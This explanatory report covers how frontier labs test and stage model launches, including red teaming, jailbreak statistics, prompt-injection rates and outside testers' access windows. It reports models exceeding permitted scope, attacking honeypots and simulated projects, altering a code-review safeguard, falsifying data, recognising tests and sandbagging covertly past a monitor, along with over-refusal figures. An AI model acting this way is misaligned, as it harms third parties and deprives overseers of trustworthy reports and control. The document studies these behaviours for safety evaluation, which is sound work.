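# How AI labs time and stage the release of frontier models

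## What happens between a trained model and a public launch?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. A lab usually offers several models at different prices, and its flagship is the most capable one it offers or is about to offer. After training a flagship, the lab spends weeks, and in some earlier cases has spent months, preparing it for launch. This work includes measuring what the model can do, attacking it to find weaknesses, giving early access to outside testers and chosen customers, adjusting its safeguards and deciding who may use it first. The public learns about most of this only afterwards, mainly from the system card, which the lab publishes with the model to report its safety tests and their results.

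A model usually goes through late training, then internal tests, outside tests and customer feedback, before the lab decides whether to release it. The lab then announces the model with a system card, sometimes previews it to a few organisations, and finally releases it widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups these steps into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what the model can reach. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. External deployment brings the risk of misuse by large numbers of people. The stages are less distinct in practice, because the steps overlap and the model often changes while people are testing it.

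### Testing a model that is still changing

As training proceeds, a lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testers work on whichever checkpoint exists when they start. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which was compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked by miclchen, outside testers received successive checkpoints of GPT-4o, an OpenAI flagship of 2024, from early March until late June. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, in the middle of that period.

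Internal testing starts with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, including dangerous things. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI ran one such evaluation on 15 emulated computer networks, each with an attack for the model to complete. GPT-5.5 completed the attack on 14 networks and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, did so on 11, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

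Other tests examine a model's safeguards: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. Labs test these by red teaming, which means attacking a model or its safeguards as an adversary would, to find failures before release. A red teamer typically looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many requests.

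Safeguards interfere with capability evaluations because a model that refuses a question about viruses scores zero on it, even if it could have answered. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff therefore run these evaluations on a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be a separate variant. So a published score can come from a version that no customer will ever use, either because the lab deliberately removed the refusals or because it kept developing the model after the test.

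OpenAI's staff were meanwhile using a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 for coding. The company took sessions from internal use of this version and of GPT-5.4, cut them off partway, and had both models continue them in a simulator. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, for instance by ignoring limits a user had set on code changes. Nearly all the misbehavior was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases for each model and level 4 never occurred.

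External evaluators are organizations outside the lab that test its models. Some are private, such as METR and Apollo Research. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release by agreement with labs. For GPT-5.5, both institutes received one checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. Apollo, which looks for deception and sabotage, compared a representative checkpoint with an earlier one. Irregular, a security company, measured hacking skill.

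Customers test whether the model is useful. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 on real work before release, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also uses their feedback as advertising. Dan Shipper, head of the company Every, described giving the model the broken version of an app that one of his best engineers had already repaired, to see whether it would produce the same kind of rewrite. GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.4 did not. OpenAI chose which testimonials to print, so they are weak evidence of how the other partners fared. Safety researchers have sometimes had a separate route to early access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited them to apply by 10 January 2025 for access to its next models, and specified that their work would not replace formal testing or red teaming.

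Meanwhile, the lab tunes the safeguards. Many of them sit outside the model, which makes late changes easier. For cybersecurity, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that sends conversations on the subject to a second, slower model, which sorts each answer into a category of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. Outside red teamers attacked successive configurations of the GPT-5.5 safeguards, and the later ones better resisted attacks that had worked before. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that these campaigns had verified, although UK AISI, which had found a universal jailbreak of its own, could not check that configuration. A panel of security advisers pointed out where the filters would obstruct legitimate defensive work. The tuning continued after launch. OpenAI warned that some users might at first find the new cyber filters annoying, and it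 opened a bounty programme for researchers who could find a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards.

### Who decides

The release decision follows the lab's safety framework, a written policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described an early version with the main parts already in place: risk thresholds set in advance, a commitment to specific measures at each threshold, and a readiness to pause development or deployment if those measures are missing.

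OpenAI's version, last revised in April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of that size, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

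OpenAI's procedure has two main documents. Staff first run automated evaluations with warning levels set in advance and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is insufficient, the group can ask for a deeper study, such as expert red teaming or laboratory trials. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well each one works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

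OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, and the advisory group cannot block it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. A committee of the board of directors may review decisions, but the board is the only body in the process that can overrule the chief executive. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

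OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. To rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, it had the model search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model kept up research campaigns for several days and found credible leads, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The advisory group read an internal version of the safeguards analysis and found the cyber protections sufficient.

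These rules are changing. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework before it did. It first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because of Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the framework, but OpenAI said the team remains.

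The law now adds requirements to this process. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, five weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework commits the company to evaluate covered models before deployment and withhold any whose remaining risk is too high. The company must also document why it accepts the remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Some decisions may also move earlier, into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning models.

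### The GPT-5.5 launch, day by day

Goldman (2026) reported on launch day that GPT-5.5 came out about six weeks after GPT-5.4. The calendar below also includes the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software, as distinct from a consumer app such as ChatGPT.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–9 April | SecureBio tests two pre-release checkpoints |
| Before 23 April, exact days not given in the card | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo and Irregular run their tests; nearly 200 partners give feedback; the Safety Advisory Group finds the cyber safeguards sufficient |
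| 23 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.5, publishes the system card and begins opening the model to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex |
| 24 April | OpenAI opens the API and adds the API safeguards to the card |
| 5 May | OpenAI publishes a card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate model |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested two checkpoints of the model with the biological content filters switched off. The later checkpoint beat every human expert score on written tests of biological knowledge. Results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive, partly because the model refused so many of them. This work ended two weeks before the launch, and OpenAI acknowledges that the checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model". SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released version. Until someone does that, its findings are good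 evidence about a similar model, and readers have to rely on OpenAI's statement about how similar it is.

On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and to Codex users on those plans and the Edu and Go plans. It told developers that the API would follow "very soon", and API access opened the next day. Goldman puts ChatGPT at more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers at the time, so the launch reached well under a tenth of the people who used the app. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the April model "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to distinguish it from Instant, which can confuse anyone reconstructing these dates later.

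### Four dates that are easy to confuse

A news report that a model "came out" on a given day may refer to its announcement, its first use outside the lab, its general availability or the publication of its test results. General availability means that anyone, or any paying customer, can use the model. GPT-5.5 was announced on 23 April, and its test results were published that day, with an addition the next day. Outside use began no later than 2 April, when SecureBio started, and perhaps earlier among the partners. The model became generally available to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April and to developers on 24 April. People readily treat the four dates as one because three of them fell within a day of each other.

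Before a public launch, a lab may use staged access, opening the model to successively larger groups. The first stage is often a limited preview, in which only chosen organisations can use the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6. It published a system card for the preview and promised an updated one for general availability, so the first test results were public before most customers could try the model.

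Whether a launch was late can depend on which release date is used. A release window is the period in which a lab or its head has publicly said a model will come out, and the slip is the number of days from the end of that window to the actual release. If a model reaches a few dozen companies within its window and everyone else a month later, the slip is zero counting from the limited release and several weeks counting from the public one.

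### The contrast with GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, in March 2023. For GPT-5.5, the first outside test with a published date began three weeks before launch. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the experts may have received access to GPT-4 some time after they were recruited, and miclchen notes that OpenAI did not state how long they had it.

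Some of the difference comes from how labs now build models. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training, and so release them more often. It therefore relies on automated evaluations that staff can repeat at each launch, with occasional deeper studies, and expects most releases to need few new safeguards. GPT-5.5 partly fits this pattern. OpenAI reused the biological protections it had described for GPT-5 and largely the same cyber threat analysis it had written for GPT-5.3 Codex. The new work focused on searching for software flaws at scale and chaining several flaws into one attack, where OpenAI judged the model strong enough to need extra restrictions.

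## What does red teaming before release test, and what does it find?

Before a launch, testers try to learn what the model can do, whether its safeguards withstand attacks, and whether it stays within its instructions when nobody is attacking it. Labs often call all three red teaming, but a good result on one question is weak evidence on the others. For example, a model that refuses every malicious user may still break into a system while carrying out an ordinary request.

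### What the model can do

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through all three kinds of test. For capability, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports automated benchmarks, trials supervised by staff experts, and work by outside companies. In the staff trials, Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and turn them into working attacks. The experts could watch for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The kernel attack took no more than 12 hours.

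Irregular's results were less alarming than OpenAI's own. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI had given Astra web access and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of a task in parallel, whereas Irregular tested it without the public internet, so the set-ups may explain some of the difference. OpenAI relied on its own results and rated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

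A capability result rarely stops a launch directly, but the launch has to wait if the required safeguards are missing, as parts of Astra's launch did. In biology, the rating depends largely on test scores. OpenAI uses four tests for the High level, with thresholds based on how well human experts do. Astra passed three of these tests and none of the four for the Critical level.

One of those High results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound, which was 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, so its percentages and OpenAI's are not comparable.

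Capability tests also become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. In one task, though, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra's success rate on that set was 31.5%. Models are also quickly getting better at these tests. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded that trend.

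### Whether the safeguards hold

Staff, automated systems, hired firms and public bodies all attack the safeguards. OpenAI's automated systems include GPT-Red, an AI agent that attacks other models. For Astra, OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, and SecureBio tested the biological protections.

OpenAI's card for Astra sets no minimum refusal rate, so the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and tries to make them slow and difficult to find. By that standard, the discovery of a universal jailbreak is not enough to block a launch, but one that was easy to find, made the model comply with many dangerous requests and still worked on launch day would be a reason to hold the model back.

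Testers can attack the bare model, with filters and monitoring switched off, or the full product. The biological testing of GPT-5.5 gave results for both. With sustained effort, expert red teamers got the model itself to give forbidden help, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases, and the launch configuration blocked every severe jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from this testing. The bare-model result shows how much forbidden help the model would give if the other safeguards failed or were misconfigured. The product result is a better guide to what an ordinary user could obtain.

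Results for the bare model are easy to confuse with results for the full system because the bare-model figures are usually worse and more often quoted. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of attacks and a filter catches 95% of the rest. Only about 0.4% get through if the two layers fail independently, but they may not, since an attack that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely. Outside testers can examine the layers one at a time if the lab lets them. In joint work on biological safeguards, OpenAI let UK AISI test with selected protections disabled and supplied model variants with some guardrails removed.

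Tests of how often a model refuses harmful requests should also measure how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, almost five times Sol's 1%.

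### Why the number of attempts matters

If a defence blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries once has a 1% chance of success, but one who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is because the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

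The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's published scores for Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The table shows what these rates would mean for a persistent attacker if every attempt were independent.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
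|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the example above) | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (before Astra) | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises their chances, but a model may also resist the same trick every time, which lowers them. It is therefore better to measure success over many attempts than to calculate it from the success rate of a single attempt. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, measured it using 1,810 prompt injections chosen from its public contests. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

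OpenAI reports a worst-case score for jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) points out that a large n has a drawback, because the automated grader must also be right every time. If the grader wrongly marked one safe answer in 200 as unsafe, a model that never gave unsafe help would still appear to fail 39% of the time over 100 attempts.

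This makes account bans look more useful, because they limit how many attempts an attacker gets, even though they don't make any single attempt less likely to work. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who loses the account after ten tries has had about a 10% chance of success. Bans protect less if the attacker can easily open another account.

### Attack, fix, retest

OpenAI asks testers for the full record of each jailbreak so that its staff can reproduce it. The staff then change the safeguards and try the attack again. To judge severity, OpenAI first looks at how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak allows, then measures how capable the model remains, because some jailbreaks leave the model too impaired to be useful. For cyber jailbreaks, it runs the jailbroken model on part of ExploitBench, and then on the whole benchmark if the first results are worrying.

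For Astra, OpenAI reran known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, but the automatic search found new ones that got Astra to help develop software attacks. OpenAI added fixes and was still testing them against adapted attacks when it published the card.

The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They had more access than a customer would, because they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own red teamers had even more access, including to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. That could explain why they found jailbreaks when the private organisations did not, although the criteria may also have excluded narrower findings.

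OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. The 200,000 hours OpenAI reports for Astra cover only one part of the testing and leave out the computing that the attacking models used, so the two totals do not show that OpenAI tested Astra less.

One weakness inherent in retesting is that a lab can train a model to refuse the exact attacks in its collection without making it more resistant to new ones. OpenAI checks for this by using some attackers only in evaluation, not in training. Outside testers who design their own attacks provide another check, and they found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5.

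### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the model's release in April 2026. It found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, which is little effort for a criminal group or a hostile state. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts over many turns.

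UK AISI rated the model behind those safeguards the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards in response, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI released the model without that verification, on the evidence that the final safeguards had worked against the severe jailbreaks from separate red-teaming campaigns. The card does not report that anyone reran UK AISI's jailbreak on the released configuration.

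Shakeel Hashim argued in the Transformer article that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He welcomed labs letting government institutes test models early, but thought the testing was of limited use if the institutes can't confirm that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. He made the same criticism of Anthropic and every other frontier lab. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he accepted that the new safeguards might hold and that account monitoring and bans added some protection.

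OpenAI gave its side in the system card, which it published before the article. It said that it had changed the safeguards, that its red-teaming campaigns supported the final version, and that it remained committed to working with UK AISI. This is a reasonable case that the safeguards had improved, but it doesn't answer the complaint about verification. Running the known jailbreak against a correctly configured version would have shown whether that attack still worked, but it would have taken another round of testing to find out whether six more hours would produce a new one.

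Later rounds of testing on the next model, GPT-5.6, found more. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the model's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the ones it received, and UK AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar methods.

### How Astra did against jailbreaks

In its post of 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI said that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the card, OpenAI got these figures by having attacker models write a fixed set of difficult prompts, giving them to each bare model and measuring the share that the model refused.

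| Prompts about | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement in cybersecurity is well outside the margin of error, with 95% confidence intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the comparison favours Astra, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that those models' low scores do not represent how they perform with real users.

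Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This makes the result more convincing than a test made up entirely of familiar attacks. The published figure combines the two halves, so it only shows that Astra refused between 83% and 100% of the held-out attacker's prompts. The lower figure assumes that Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers.

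Cybersecurity was also Astra's weakest category, and the one in which OpenAI rates the model Critical. If the prompts worked independently, an attacker with ten prompts of this quality would get at least one past the model without its filters about 59% of the time. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker would almost always succeed. Astra is clearly better, but OpenAI still needs the filters because attacks would often succeed without them.

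OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could hold a conversation and adjust to its replies. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, and they differed considerably from the ones it had used. Astra again did better than earlier models. This is probably the more realistic test, since people rarely give up after one prompt.

The shorter accounts omit most of this. The 1 September post gives the two percentages but doesn't mention that the prompts targeted older models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" but gives no refusal rate.

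The card describes no attempt by UK AISI to break Astra's safeguards, although the institute had found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The two sets of UK AISI tests it describes cover whether Astra stays within its instructions and how easily people can monitor it. The outside evidence on jailbreaks for Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, comes from SecureBio and from companies that OpenAI engaged.

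### Whether the model keeps to its instructions

To test for unauthorised actions, testers give the model a legitimate task, add a tempting shortcut or a barrier, and watch what it does. OpenAI treats such actions as one of two routes to severe cyber harm, alongside deliberate misuse. It now has alignment tests that can block a version of Astra from internal use as a coding agent. It does not publish a pass mark for public launch, either for unauthorised actions or for jailbreaks.

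OpenAI based one of its tests on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents working on a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. Staff took the hardest problems from that benchmark and added a honeypot, a second target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never did so, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 1 September post gives 56%, and an updated version of the test later put attempts at 59.6%.

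Astra did less well on a test of ordinary barriers at work, such as a message denying access. It looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned the answers. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the controls that might have stopped the model.

UK AISI got a more worrying result from a harder test. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could do no real damage. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

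Clearer instructions removed nearly all of the problem, which a developer could find reassuring. But Astra had often considered the limits of the exercise before it crossed them. It usually asked for permission, yet in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. OpenAI's honeypot test had found no attacks, which shows how much the results depend on the situation the testers choose. UK AISI found no sabotage when Astra helped with simulated AI safety research.

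Similar behaviour has appeared in ordinary testing. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the permitted scope during a routine cyber evaluation. It identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or held back corrections. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because the testing was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

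### When a model recognises the test

A safety test is supposed to predict how a model will behave in real use. If the model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it treats the situation as having no real stakes. OpenAI says testers can treat such results like those from a test whose questions the model saw during training.

Evaluators look for recognition in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of it in 11.7% of samples from GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. In later tests at equal reasoning effort, the rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra. At Astra's maximum effort, it was 50.6%.

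A high score can be hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, when a high score would work against it. On one such test, the model kept its accuracy at 99.6%. But in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to sandbag, its reasoning showed that it suspected an alignment test, and in some it named the type of test. Its score may therefore reflect honesty or knowledge of which answer the testers wanted.

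If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise, testing understates how often it misbehaves. Its true rate of misbehaviour is twice the measured rate if it recognises half of the tests, and 100 times the measured rate if it recognises 99% of them. Astra would still look far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Apollo's data-falsification task after a twofold correction, but not after a 100-fold one.

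The published rates cannot rule out the second case, because they count only recognition that the model writes down. Astra also has more control over what it writes than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When UK AISI told the models to follow a rule in their chain of thought, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. OpenAI found in one test that telling Astra about a monitor made it write down less of its reasoning.

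Models can also distort capability tests by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor reading the chain of thought detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

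Astra was instructed to behave this way, and OpenAI does not report that it sandbagged without being told to. The possibility that Astra hid some ability matters most for the ratings where it fell below a threshold, such as AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity it had already reached the top level, so hidden ability could not have raised its rating.

UK AISI had the opposite problem in its internet test. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had identified the targets as fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, other labs' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permitted scope. A model that attacks only targets it classifies as fake could therefore still attack real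 ones. UK AISI was running further experiments to measure how much signs of a simulation affected Astra's actions.

Labs can make models less likely to recognise a test by building it from ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, the same kind of simulation it had run for GPT-5.5. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, to carry out an urgent request, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.

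Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, a far lower rate than in Apollo's tests but higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence that the improvement is real, although the check would miss any suspicions the models didn't write down.

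## How long do outside testers get, and is it enough?

Outside testers usually get about a week with a new flagship model before launch, while the two published standards for testing time set four working weeks as the norm. A week can be enough to find a serious failure. UK AISI, for example, found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours. It is much harder to show in a week that a model has no serious failures, and for two launches in 2026, Apollo Research said its short tests gave little evidence either way.

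### The access record

Labs don't publish testing windows systematically, but some system cards and evaluators' reports give a duration, and miclchen has collected the quotations. In the table below, the rows for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the row for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's system card, and the other rows come from miclchen's quotations. The last column counts weekdays and ignores public holidays.

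| Model and launch | Evaluator | Documented window | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3–9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | about 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10–15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | 20 |
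| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November to preliminary findings on 14 November | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
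| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, end not stated | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | 3 at most |

Leaving out Apollo's work on Opus 4.6, whose length is uncertain, the median window is five working days. Only GPT-5 reaches 20.

The time outside testers get has both risen and fallen. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from five working days for GPT-4.5 to 20 for GPT-5 within six months, then fell to about nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from five days to six, then fell to three.

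A lot of outside testing is missing from the table because nobody has published its dates. Only one of GPT-5.5's five outside evaluators, SecureBio, has a dated window, and OpenAI gave no dates for UK AISI's or SecureBio's tests of Astra. The undated windows could be longer or shorter than the dated ones, so the median is only a rough guide. It is consistent with *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which reports that early access for independent organisations has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

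Some testers with closer ties to a lab get longer. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking successive checkpoints of GPT-5, with more than 70 experts taking part. But as miclchen points out, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent third party.

### The 20-day standard

The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes a period of at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, is more limited, describing 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Both wordings let a lab argue that a modest update needs less time, and a lab that releases a new model every couple of months can describe most of its models as updates.

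Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) read the EU Code more strictly in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat 20 business days as the minimum, even for minor updates to an existing model, and found no lab that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than that. GPT-4o might be an exception, since its red teamers started about two and a half months before the May 2024 launch, but OpenAI did not state how long any one of them had access.

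GPT-5 meets the standard by the most generous count. OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. But METR described its evaluation as three weeks of work, or about 15 business days, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the launch. METR shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August, so OpenAI had three full working days to act on them before launch day.

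Anthropic gave UK AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025 and launched the model the following Monday. That left five business days for testing, a quarter of the standard. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice" and acknowledged the "very rapid turnaround".

### Why access is longer than working time

The period from first access to launch includes time when nobody is testing. Evaluators have to connect the model to their own software, wait for corrected checkpoints, analyse the results and write them up, and the lab needs time to respond. If UK AISI spent one day setting up its tests of Sonnet 4.5 and another writing up its findings, it had three days left for testing.

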